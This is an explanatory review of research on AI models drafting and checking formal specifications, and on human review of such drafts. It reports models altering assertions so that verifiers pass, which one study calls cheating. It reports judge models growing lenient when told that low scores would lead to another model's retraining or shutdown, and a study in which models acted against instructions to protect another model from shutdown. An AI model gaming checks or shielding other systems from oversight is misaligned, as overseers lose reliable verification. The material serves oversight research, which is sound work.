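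The table shows how often programs passed with each model's specifications. The last column, calculated from these results, gives the chance that a program that passed is faulty, assuming correct and faulty programs are equally common. This chance is f / (c + f), where c is the share of correct programs that pass and f is the share of faulty programs that pass.

| Model | Correct programs that passed | Faulty programs that passed | Chance that a passing program is faulty |
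|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 13% |

The shares of faulty programs that passed are small partly because most specifications failed for every kind of program. Many had grammatical errors or were too hard to prove. On faulty programs with no branches or loops, where proofs are easiest, 43 per cent of GPT-5.4-mini's grammatically correct specifications let the program pass. GPT-5.5 did much better overall than the other two models. Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so all three might do better in normal use.

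Across the three models, 111 of the specifications that let a faulty program pass were misled and 74 were weak. This split is less certain than the total because the labelling method may count some misled specifications as weak. Wang and colleagues assigned the labels automatically, by running each program on test cases and recording when it violated its specification, but a program that provably meets its specification shouldn't violate it unless a test breaks the precondition. They also had people classify a sample of 150 specifications, who found 48 misled and 27 weak, so the misled kind is probably more common.

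One reason for copying is that it makes proofs easier. In one problem, a shape begins as a single cell and grows at each step by adding all the neighbouring cells, which gives 1 cell, then 5, then 13. A correct program computes the number at step n as 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only this program, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and the verifier proved it at once. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the shape step by step, as the requirement does, and the verifier couldn't prove that the steps lead to the formula. The second specification was more faithful to the requirement, but only the first passed. If the program had mistakenly computed 2n(n + 1) + 1 and GPT-5.5 had copied that, the verifier would have proved the wrong formula just as easily.

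Repeated revision can make a specification more likely to match the program, even when the program is faulty. Wang and colleagues let the models revise their specifications using the verifier's messages, with a model judging when to stop. For GPT-5.4-mini, the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose from 220 to 291. But for GPT-5.5, the number peaked after the first round of revision. Wang and colleagues suggest that later rounds may have moved some of its specifications towards the faulty code.

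A misled specification resembles self-approval because the standard comes from the thing it is supposed to judge. An agent can't fail a test copied from its own behaviour. But people wrote the faulty programs in this study, so the models were adapting to whatever code they were given rather than defending their own work.

### Altered assertions

Sometimes a model changes a standard that somebody else set. In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models 630 C programs. Each program contained at least one assertion, a statement that must hold at a certain point in the program. The models had to add the surrounding specifications that the verifier needs to prove the assertion. Because they returned the whole program, they could also change the code or the assertion.

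Xu and colleagues compared each output with the original and found changes in 9 to 73 per cent of them, depending on the model and the set of programs. Many of the changes look like habit, as when a model rewrote the definition of a constant without affecting the result. But when Xu and colleagues stopped counting altered outputs as successes, the measured success rate fell by about a fifth on average. For Llama 3.3 on the newer programs, the single-attempt success rate fell from 3.56 to 0.25 per cent, so nearly all its apparent successes had involved a change. The success rate generally fell less for models that reasoned before answering.

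In one case that Xu and colleagues describe as cheating, the original assertion required every entry in a list to be 0. The model changed it to allow an entry of 1 under a certain condition, and the proof then succeeded. The new assertion was weaker in form, but the condition could apply only beyond about the 16 millionth entry and the list had fewer than 100,000, so the two assertions were equivalent for this program. The change only made the proof easier, but an approver couldn't assume that the next change would also be harmless.

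### Do the models favour themselves?

These studies show that models write loose specifications, copy faults from code and sometimes alter a standard to pass, but not that they write looser specifications for themselves than for others. The models in Yan and colleagues' and Wang and colleagues' studies were specifying programs they hadn't written. In Xu and colleagues' study, the changes helped the model complete its own task, but a model might have made the same changes to help somebody else pass the verifier.

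One pattern in Qian and colleagues' results suggests that the models were not writing specifications for their own convenience. If they had been, their programs should have passed more often against their own specifications than against the reference ones. In the tests with one attempt per task, the models did worse with their own specifications in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and programming language, and Kimi-K2.7-Code tied at 91 in the other. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, produced 34 valid C programs with its own specifications and 69 with the reference ones.

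This looks much more like limited skill than favouritism, because the models often made their own work harder. However, Qian and colleagues caution that a reference specification also gives the model information about the task, which helps it write the program. That help could hide a mild tendency to omit inconvenient requirements.

Programming tasks may also reveal little about self-favouring. A specification for returning the larger of two numbers doesn't restrict anything the model might do later. A rule about payments, approvals or access to tools would restrict an agent that runs on the same model, so any disposition to avoid such limits would be more likely to appear. Contest problems could therefore miss self-favouring that exists, and they could also make ordinary weakness look like self-favouring.

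Researchers could adapt Qian and colleagues' method fairly easily to test whether a model drafts differently for itself than for an unrelated system. The model would write specifications for the same tasks under two conditions. In a random half of the instructions, researchers would tell it that it must write the program itself, and in the other half, that a model from another developer will. They would then compare its specifications with a hidden reference specification to see whether it missed more obligations when drafting for itself.

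The comparison is harder for rules that bind agents, because one agent may simply be more difficult to specify than another. A second drafter helps with this. Let L(A, B) be the percentage of obligations that drafter A misses when it writes rules for an agent that runs on model B. The evidence for self-favouring is then:

$$\big[L(A,A)-L(A,B)\big]-\big[L(B,A)-L(B,B)\big]$$

Suppose A misses 30 per cent of the obligations for its own agent and 20 per cent for B's. The 10-point gap could mean that A favours itself or that its agent is harder to specify. If B misses 28 per cent for A's agent and 18 per cent for its own, subtracting B's gap from A's gives 10 − 10 = 0. Both drafters find A's agent harder to specify, and neither favours itself. If B instead misses 22 per cent for A's agent and 27 per cent for its own, the result is 10 − (−5) = 15 points, which is what one would expect if both drafters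 were more lenient towards themselves.

An experiment like this would need roughly 1,500 drafts in each of two groups to reliably detect a difference of 5 percentage points in how often drafts miss something. This estimate uses the standard formula for comparing proportions and assumes that about 40 per cent of drafts miss something. AI drafters make that many drafts affordable, although several drafts of the same task give less information than drafts of different tasks.

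A clear difference would be fairly convincing, but finding none would be harder to interpret. The model might not believe the instructions about who will be bound, or it might recognise the exercise as a test. It might also have no stake in a small programming task but a considerable one in rules that govern its later work. Researchers could address the last problem by simulating a company where the agent has to work under the rules its drafter wrote.

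## Does a separate but related model remove the conflict?

Having another model do the drafting or checking helps, but less than one might expect, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. A company that doesn't trust its payments agent to write its own limits might ask an older version of the agent's model to write them or check the agent's draft. RoboGuard does a limited version of this by using a separate copy of the planner's model as its drafter.

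A second model could still approve a bad draft because it shares the drafter's blind spots, prefers text that resembles its own, or acts to protect the system that the rule would limit. The evidence for shared blind spots is strong. The preference for similar text is real but smaller than early studies suggested, and the evidence for protective behavior is recent and hard to interpret.

### The arithmetic of two checks

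Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of the faults in drafted rules. If their misses are independent, both miss the same fault only 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). Dalrymple and colleagues generalize this calculation to redundant safety components, on the explicit condition that failures are independent. One of their examples is an ensemble of different models that looks for malicious inputs.

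Let r be the correlation between the two checkers' misses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they miss exactly the same faults. If each misses a share p of the faults, the share that both miss is:

$$p^2+r\,p(1-p)=0.01+0.09\,r$$

With r = 0.5, both checkers miss 5.5 per cent of the faults, more than five times the figure for independent checkers.

Dividing by 0.1 gives 0.1 + 0.9r, the chance that the second checker misses a fault the first one missed. The chance would be the same if the second checker could never detect a share r of those faults and caught nine in ten of the others. The same arithmetic applies if the first model is the drafter and a "miss" is a fault it leaves in its own draft.

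| Correlation r | Faults that both miss | Of 100 faults that got past the first model, how many get past the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.24 | 3.2% | 32 |
| 0.39 | 4.5% | 45 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

The value of a second model therefore depends heavily on r, which researchers have measured in several ways.

### Shared blind spots

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to classify 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and a majority vote of 100 people supplied the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that the panel of nine was worth:

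$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}\approx 2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. People also disagreed on some of the pairs, so a few of the models' errors may be defensible. But even on the pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models were worth only about 2.7 independent votes.

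Kohli found that errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer than between models from different developers, with averages of 0.44 and 0.39. A company would probably expect a much larger difference. The three highest correlations were all between models from different developers. However, this comparison is weak evidence because the panel contained only two pairs from the same developer.

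In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared many more models, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the leaderboard with 71 models, against 33 per cent expected by chance. On the leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. There, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 more percentage points of agreement, and sharing an architecture with about 8. Related models agreed more often, but most of the agreement was present without a shared developer or architecture.

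Different company names are also weak evidence that two models are unrelated. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provides the closest measurement of sister models, because it includes two judges that differ only in the random seed used in training. Their errors had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. If those figures carried over to checking specifications, a sister model would miss 45 of every 100 faults that the drafter missed, and a different model would miss 32. Using a different model would then be worthwhile, but many faults would still go undetected.

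### Why better models share more of their mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure removes the agreement that one would expect by chance:

$$k=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}$$

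Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both be wrong on 1 per cent, so c_exp is 0.82. If they agree on 91 per cent, k is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Raising agreement from 82 to 91 per cent increases the share of faults that both models miss from 1 to 5.5 per cent, as in the case above.

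Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and applied it to 130 models. They grouped the models by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more alike their mistakes were. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors.

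Better models can still make better checkers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that as models get stronger, they become less effective at checking their own solutions but more effective at checking solutions from other model families. The two results are compatible because stronger models also make fewer mistakes. Suppose two weak checkers each miss 20 per cent of faults with a correlation of 0.3, and two strong ones each miss 5 per cent with a correlation of 0.5. Both weak checkers would miss the same fault 8.8 per cent of the time, and both strong ones only 2.6 per cent. But a company that assumed the strong checkers' errors were independent would expect a joint miss rate of 0.25 per cent, about a tenth of the actual rate.

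### A shared mistake in detail

The studies so far used exam questions and short classification tasks. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested a task closer to formalization, in which AI agents turned a written specification into precise code. The study repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote versions of the same missile-defence program, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict.

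In the new version, 48 programs by AI agents passed an initial screen. The agents used models from several developers and wrote in three programming languages. Ron and colleagues ran every program on the same million random inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

Much of the overlap came from one geometric error. The program had to decide whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that encloses them. Many of the agents instead computed the circle that passes through all three points. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this fault would wrongly conclude that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

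The two circles are the same for many triangles, so the faulty version often gives the right answer. It's probably also the more familiar formula, which would explain why agents built on different models chose it. Ron and colleagues traced another shared fault to an ambiguity in the specification. Changing the model does little to prevent such a fault, because every model is given the same ambiguous text.

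### Preference for familiar text

A checker might also accept a draft because it resembles what the checker would have written. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a language model's tendency to favour its own output over texts by people or other models. Under this definition, a model can prefer its own text without recognising it or having any idea of itself.

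Self-preference is easy to overestimate, because a good model may prefer its own answers when they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate in this sense. Harmful self-preference, where a model favours its own answer although it is objectively worse, persisted mainly where the model had done badly on the task. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but they favoured those wrong answers more strongly.

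Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added another control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* A judge that has answered a question wrongly may also fail to recognise the right answer, and may then vote for a wrong one whoever wrote it. So they compared the judge's votes for its own wrong answer with its votes for another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout had seemed to give its own wrong answers about 35 per cent of its vote, but it favoured them over other models' wrong answers by only 6.5 points. One smaller model favoured other models' wrong answers over its own. Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant.

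Some preference remains after such corrections, and it extends to related models. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured their own family. Much of the effect was related to the probability that the judge model assigns to the text's exact sequence of words. This suggests that the preference comes more from the text being familiar than from its source being a related model.

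Shared errors can also look like preference. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the right answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. A judge that makes the same mistake as another model will mark the wrong answer as right even if it has no preference for that model. Rewording a draft might weaken a preference for familiar text, but it wouldn't help a checker detect an error it shares with the drafter.

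### Traits that pass between models

Developers sometimes train one model on another's output, which could make a checker resemble the drafter in unintended ways. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, and showed it even when the question wasn't about its favourite animal.

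If a drafter tended to write loose rules, a checker trained on its output might acquire the same tendency, even if the developer had removed every specification from the training data. This is speculative, because a fondness for cats is very different from leniency about payments. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which adjusts a model by training a small set of added weights. If that is right, other training methods might avoid the problem.

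### Concern for another model

A checker with no blind spot and no bias toward familiar wording could still judge more leniently because of how its verdict would affect the constrained system. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether such consequences influence a judge. Three models judged whether 1,520 answers were safe. In some runs, the instructions added that low scores would get the model that wrote the answers retrained or permanently shut down, or that high scores would get it widely released.

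All three judges tended to become more lenient. On one set of borderline answers, a DeepSeek judge flagged 33.1 per cent as unsafe when it had not been told of any consequences.

| What the judge read about consequences | Borderline answers flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.1% |
| Low scores lead to retraining | 26.0% |
| Low scores lead to permanent shutdown | 30.8% |
| High scores lead to wide release | 23.3% |

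This judge was least affected by the threat that a low score would lead to the other model's shutdown. Gupta and colleagues had predicted that it would be most lenient in this case, as a judge protecting the other model should be. They suggest that training has given the judges a general tendency to avoid conflict. A useful further test would make leniency harmful to the model under review, for instance by having high scores lead to its shutdown. A protective judge should then become stricter.

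The result is worrying whatever explains it. Gupta and colleagues searched the DeepSeek judge's written reasoning in 4,560 judgements for any mention of the consequences and found none. A company therefore couldn't rely on a checker's written reasoning to show that something other than the draft had influenced its verdict.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, gives more direct evidence of protectiveness. All eight models it tested sometimes acted against their instructions, without being asked, to protect another model from shutdown. They did so even when the other model hadn't been cooperative, though more when it had. If this is a general disposition towards other AI systems, choosing a checker from another developer wouldn't remove it. But protecting a model from shutdown is very different from approving a loose payments rule, and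 a model might do one without the other.

Experiments on groups of models suggest simpler explanations. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that models follow a consensus more readily when it comes from other AI systems, but could not establish whether training causes this. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) had agents from 18 models share points in small societies with arbitrary group labels. The agents favoured their own group when they had seen its members do so. When Chen scripted the histories, the favouritism almost disappeared if members had treated both groups equally and reversed if they had favoured the other group. Chen therefore interprets the favouritism as conformity. If so, a checker that had seen a long record of sister models approving one another's drafts might approve them too, while one that saw only the draft would have less reason to.

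None of these experiments tested whether a model is more lenient towards a specification that would bind a related model. Such a test would need to give the same checker the same draft, changing only what the checker is told about which system the draft limits.

### What each kind of checker might miss in the payments rule

The table applies this evidence to four faulty drafts of the £500 rule. The entries are predictions, since the experiments didn't involve rules for agents.

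| Fault in the draft | A sister of the drafter | An unrelated vendor's model |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is £5,000 instead of £500 | Probably catches it | Probably catches it |
| The draft limits each payment instead of the total | May accept it, if both models learned from training that rewarded easy proofs | More likely to catch it |
| The total restarts at midnight | May miss it | May miss it too, if daily totals are common in the code that both models learned from |
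| The limit leaves out the refund tool | Misses it unless somebody supplies a list of the agent's tools | Misses it for the same reason |

The midnight fault resembles the mistake with the circles. Code that totals payments by day is common and gives the right answer for most payments, so models from two vendors could both learn to treat "in any 24 hours" as "per day". The refund tool is a different problem, because a checker can't account for a tool it hasn't been told about.

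### When a related checker is worth having

A related model can still catch random errors, such as a wrong digit, a missing clause or a reversed inequality. If it reads the draft afresh, it is unlikely to repeat them.

Ron and colleagues measured this benefit by combining their programs into every group of three and letting each group decide by majority vote. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, while groups of three failed on an average of 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. Voting removed most individual mistakes, but it couldn't remove a mistake that two members of a group shared.

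The same pattern shows when a related checker is worth paying for. Suppose a drafter has left 100 faults in its rules. Forty are blind spots that a related model shares, and the other 60 are slips, of which the related model catches nine in ten. It catches 54 faults in a few seconds of computing and leaves 46. A second related model with the same blind spots would catch only about five more. An unrelated model that shared only half of the 40 blind spots, and also caught nine in ten of the other faults, would catch about 23 more. So one related checker is usually worth having, but after that the company should spend its money on a different kind of check.

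Taking a majority vote among many models can also discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. Some of those answers were presumably lucky guesses, but a lone objection to a draft may still be worth reading when every other checker approves, though some of these objections will be false alarms.

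The benefit also depends on what the approver does next. Suppose she would catch half of the 100 faults on her own, leaving 50. With a checker whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the drafter's, 55 faults reach her, and if she still catches half of them, about 28 remain. But if she doesn't read the draft because the checker approved it, all 55 remain, and the company is worse off than with no checker.

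## What happens when people review a draft they did not write?

A person who reviews a drafted specification has to judge whether its rules are right and also think of any rules that are missing. Experiments suggest that people find it hard to judge even short formulas. There is less direct evidence on missing rules, but studies of doctors and writers suggest that a draft influences what people then write, and sometimes what they think.

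### Judging formulas in a simple game

Robot specifications often use temporal logic, the family of formal languages RoboGuard uses for its constraints. Researchers frequently call these formulas interpretable, meaning people can read them and tell how the system will behave. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked at 25 papers that made this claim and found that none had tested it on people, so they ran their own test. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a version that deals with measured quantities and puts time limits on requirements.

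Most of the 62 participants came from the general public, and some were recruited from research groups in formal methods. They judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it reaches a flag and brings it home while avoiding the red agents, which never move. A specification counted as valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win.

An invented specification for such a game shows why this is difficult:

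$$\mathrm{F}_{[0,20]}\,\mathrm{flag}\;\wedge\;\mathrm{F}_{[0,30]}\,\mathrm{home}$$

The agent must be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps and at home at some point in the first 30. If it starts at home, it meets the second requirement before it moves. It can then walk to the flag, stay there and lose. A rule that required a person to approve each payment "at some point" could have the same fault, because an approval given after the money was sent would satisfy it.

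Each participant judged 30 cases and chose between three answers: the specification was valid, no plan could satisfy it, or some plan that satisfied it would lose. On average they were right 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random would give 33 per cent, but because half of the specifications were valid, answering "valid" every time would give about 50 per cent.

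Participants judged specifications valid more often than not, even when the specifications allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, and suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Someone approving a weak payments rule could easily make the same mistake, because the rule would also permit plenty of harmless payments.

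Suppose a company has 100 drafted rules, 20 of them faulty, and a reviewer accepts 80 per cent of the sound rules and catches 35 per cent of the faulty ones. These figures are invented, but they reflect the same tendency to approve. She approves 64 sound rules and 13 faulty ones, so about 17 per cent of the approved rules are faulty, compared with 20 per cent of the draft.

Training in formal methods helped only a little. The correlation between participants' familiarity with the subject and their scores was 0.28. The 13 participants most familiar with it were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, so a company couldn't use an expert's confidence to decide which approvals to trust.

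Changing the presentation didn't measurably help either. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but Siu and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy. So when a product translates a formal draft back into English, the draft becomes more pleasant to read, but the customer still has to work out everything the rule allows.

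These scores probably understate what a good approver could do. The game was new to everyone, and participants lost only a small payment when they approved a bad specification. A clerk who has dealt with fake suppliers would know better what to look for. On the other hand, the specifications were short, with at most 49 symbols, and the game had only one simple aim.

### How people misread temporal logic

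Some errors come from misunderstanding the language. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied these errors in linear temporal logic, the language that RoboGuard uses. The project began after two of the researchers watched a roboticist make a mistake while introducing the logic at a research talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience spotted it.

Over two years, students on a university logic course and researchers who had used the logic before took tests in which they turned short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

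| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| Students who explained their reasoning aloud, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

People made about half as many mistakes reading formulas as writing them, which favours AI drafting. But at the researchers' error rate, a reader would still misread seven or eight rules in a draft of fifty. The reading questions were also easier than an approver's job, since they tested only whether people understood what a formula meant, not whether they could judge if it was the right rule.

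One common mistake was to add the word "always" where the formula didn't contain it. In this logic, a formula without G at the front describes only the starting moment. Compare two versions of a rule that large payments need approval:

$$\mathrm{large}\Rightarrow\mathrm{approved}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{G}\,(\mathrm{large}\Rightarrow\mathrm{approved})$$

The version on the right applies at every step, but the one on the left applies only at the first, so under it an agent that starts with a small payment can do anything afterwards. A reader who supplies the missing "always" will approve a rule that restricts almost nothing, believing it is strict. Four of the researchers' wrong answers came from a single formula of this kind.

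Many people also misread "until". Suppose a draft requires a payment to stay on hold until a person approves it:

$$\mathrm{held}\;\mathrm{U}\;\mathrm{approved}$$

The formula requires the hold to last until the approval, and it also requires the approval to come eventually. Half of the 2021 students and 9 of the 11 students in 2022 missed this second requirement, though only two of the researchers did. In this case the formula is stricter than the reader thinks. A fraudulent payment that stayed on hold forever would violate the rule, so somebody would eventually have to approve it. The company wants a weaker form of "until", which allows the hold to last forever.

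Errors like these are fairly predictable, so they are more worrying when the drafter has a stake in the result. Training that rewarded approval could produce drafts like those of an agenda setter, and it could also favour loose formulas that people tend to read as strict.

### Making reviewers find examples

Reviewers might do better if they had to work through a specification instead of only reading it. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *STL*, tested this on 55 people with a similar game. The agent had to reach its goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of an opponent. This time participants could answer only "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would give 50 per cent.

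One group only judged the specifications. Two other groups also had to support each answer with example routes. They had to draw three routes that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, a program also flagged routes that broke the specification.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
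|---|---|---|
| Judged only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes and received feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The exercise roughly doubled the time taken, but the differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant. With about 15 people left in each group after exclusions, the study could have missed a modest benefit. In the group without feedback, 34 per cent of the routes didn't satisfy the specification, so many participants were drawing conclusions from invalid examples.

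The overall score of 65 per cent is much higher than the 45 per cent in the earlier study, partly because participants had fewer answers to choose from. If participants either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it in about 18 per cent of cases in the earlier study and 30 per cent in the later one. The later study found no significant effect of formal-methods training or of whether the specification was valid, so the affirmation bias may depend on the task.

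The exercise also has a logical weakness. A single losing route proves that a specification is invalid, but three winning routes do little to show that it is valid. An approver could list three genuine invoices that the payments rule handles correctly and still miss the fake supplier. One participant in the study took a better approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people who look for loopholes professionally, such as compliance officers and forensic accountants, might make better reviewers than logicians, but they didn't test this.

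People could also review a specification without seeing any formulas. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which a person labels example runs as acceptable or unacceptable, and a program discards every candidate formula that conflicts with a label. For the payments rule, a clerk might see two £300 payments to the same new supplier an hour apart and say whether the agent should have stopped the second. She can answer from her knowledge of payments, without having to read logic. The method can't help with a danger that none of the examples contains, though, and if the drafter chooses the examples, the drafter also chooses which dangers she considers.

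### The competence shadow

A reviewer could read every formula correctly and still approve a specification that leaves out something important. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) offers a mathematical model of how this might happen. The model is about hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a machine could cause harm, but it applies naturally to specifications, which can omit dangers in the same way.

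The competence shadow occurs when an AI draft narrows a person's thinking. Siddique's example is a robot that cares for elderly people at home. An AI trained on general robotics might list mechanical failures and collisions but overlook how a person with dementia could respond to the robot. An engineer who starts from that list may spend her time thinking of more mechanical failures.

In the model, the AI finds 65 per cent of the dangers, and a person working alone finds 85 per cent. If the draft had no effect on her, she would also find 85 per cent of the dangers it missed, and together they would find almost 95 per cent. Siddique then supposes that the draft and its consequences reduce her chance of finding a missing danger in four ways:

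- **Scope framing, 0.8.** The draft suggests what kinds of danger are relevant, and only 80 per cent of the possibilities remain easy to think of. An approver who reads fifty rules about payees may never think about refunds.
- **Attention, 0.3.** She spends 70 per cent of her effort checking what the draft contains, which leaves 30 per cent for looking beyond it.
- **Retained dissent, 0.7.** When she does find something that the AI left out, she doubts herself and drops it 30 per cent of the time.
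- **Time, 0.6.** Her managers see that the AI wrote its draft in minutes and cut the time for the analysis by 40 per cent.

The model multiplies these factors together. If q_AI is the share of dangers that the AI finds and q_h the share that the person finds alone, the expected share in the final list is:

$$Q=q_{AI}+(1-q_{AI})\times 0.8\times 0.3\times 0.7\times 0.6\times q_h$$

If the value is 0.65 for the AI and 0.85 for the person, Q is 0.68. Out of 100 dangers, the draft lists 65 and the reviewer adds only three of the remaining 35. She would have found 85 if she had worked alone with enough time.

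| Effects included | Expected share of dangers found |
|---|---|
| None | 94.8% |
| Scope framing | 88.8% |
| Scope framing and attention | 72.1% |
| Scope framing, attention and retained dissent | 70.0% |
| All four | 68.0% |

Siddique states that the values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The attention factor makes the biggest difference in this table, but it is open to doubt because it assumes that a reviewer who spends 30 per cent of her effort searching finds only 30 per cent as much. The first hour of a search usually turns up more than the last. Even if the factor were 0.6 instead of 0.3, though, the result would rise only to 71 per cent, well below 85 per cent.

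The paper also calculates how good the AI must be for a reviewed draft to match a person working alone. It gives a threshold of 0.74, but this doesn't follow from its own formula. Multiplying the four factors gives a = 0.1008, and the condition is then:

$$q_{AI}\;\ge\;\frac{q_h(1-a)}{1-a\,q_h}=\frac{0.85\times 0.8992}{1-0.1008\times 0.85}\approx 0.84$$

An AI at 0.74 would give a final result of about 76 per cent. The corrected threshold strengthens Siddique's argument, because the AI must find almost as many dangers as the person before a single reviewer can safely start from its draft.

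### Four ways of working

Siddique compares this arrangement with three others, using the same figures for the person and the AI.

| Way of working | What it would mean for the payments rules | Expected share found |
|---|---|---|
| The AI drafts and a person reviews | Staff read the model's list of rules and amend it | 68% |
| People and the AI work independently, then combine results | Staff and the model write separate lists, and a lead analyst merges them | 88% |
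| The AI does only supporting work | Staff think of the rules, and the model formats and cross-references them | 84% |
| A person goes first and the AI looks for gaps | Staff write a list, and the model suggests what they missed | 90% |

The last arrangement does well because the person does her own thinking before she sees any AI output. Siddique assumes that the person's list narrows the AI's search by 30 per cent and that she accepts 70 per cent of the dangers it correctly adds, so the AI adds about 5 points to her 85 per cent. The third arrangement falls slightly below 85 per cent because the supporting work may include some real safety decisions. For example, choosing a template can also determine which dangers the document has a place for.

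The table's comparison is uneven because the 88 per cent for independent work assumes three human analysts, while the 68 per cent for reviewing a draft assumes one reviewer. The figure for reviewing rises to 73 per cent with three reviewers, and the figure for independent work falls to 84 per cent with one analyst. That 84 per cent is slightly below the figure for a person working alone, which is odd because adding the AI's findings to a person's list can't make it shorter. The drop occurs because the model deducts for blind spots that everybody shares only when the work is independent.

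Time makes an even bigger difference. The 68 per cent figure includes the cut in time but the 90 per cent figure doesn't, although Siddique says that time pressure also affects a person who goes first. If that person's chance of finding each danger fell by the same 40 per cent, she would find 51 per cent of the dangers alone, and the AI's suggestions would bring the total to about 67 per cent, which is no better than reviewing a draft. With full time, the totals are 90 per cent for going first and 70 per cent for reviewing a draft, so going first has a large advantage only if the company gives her enough time.

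If a company is going to cut the time anyway, a reviewed AI draft is better than the realistic alternative, which is a rushed person working without one. By the same calculation, the reviewed draft covers 68 per cent of the dangers, compared with 51 per cent for the rushed person.

Siddique's model also leaves out the conflict of interest. It treats all omissions alike, whether or not they suit the drafter, and assumes that everything the AI lists is correct and that the reviewer keeps all of it. A drafter with a stake could leave out the dangers that reviewers are least likely to think of, or include a rule that addresses a danger too weakly. The weak rule may do more harm than an omission, because the reviewer sees the danger on the list and considers it dealt with. For example, a reviewer who sees "limit payments to new suppliers" on the list has little reason to ask whether the limit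 restarts at midnight.

### Doctors who edit AI replies

Some hospitals use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and a doctor edits the drafts before sending them. Researchers can therefore observe experts reviewing drafts in their own field.

Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, asked six cancer specialists to answer simulated messages. The doctors first wrote replies as they normally would, then edited drafts by GPT-4 until they were fit to send. Each doctor worked on 26 of the 100 messages.

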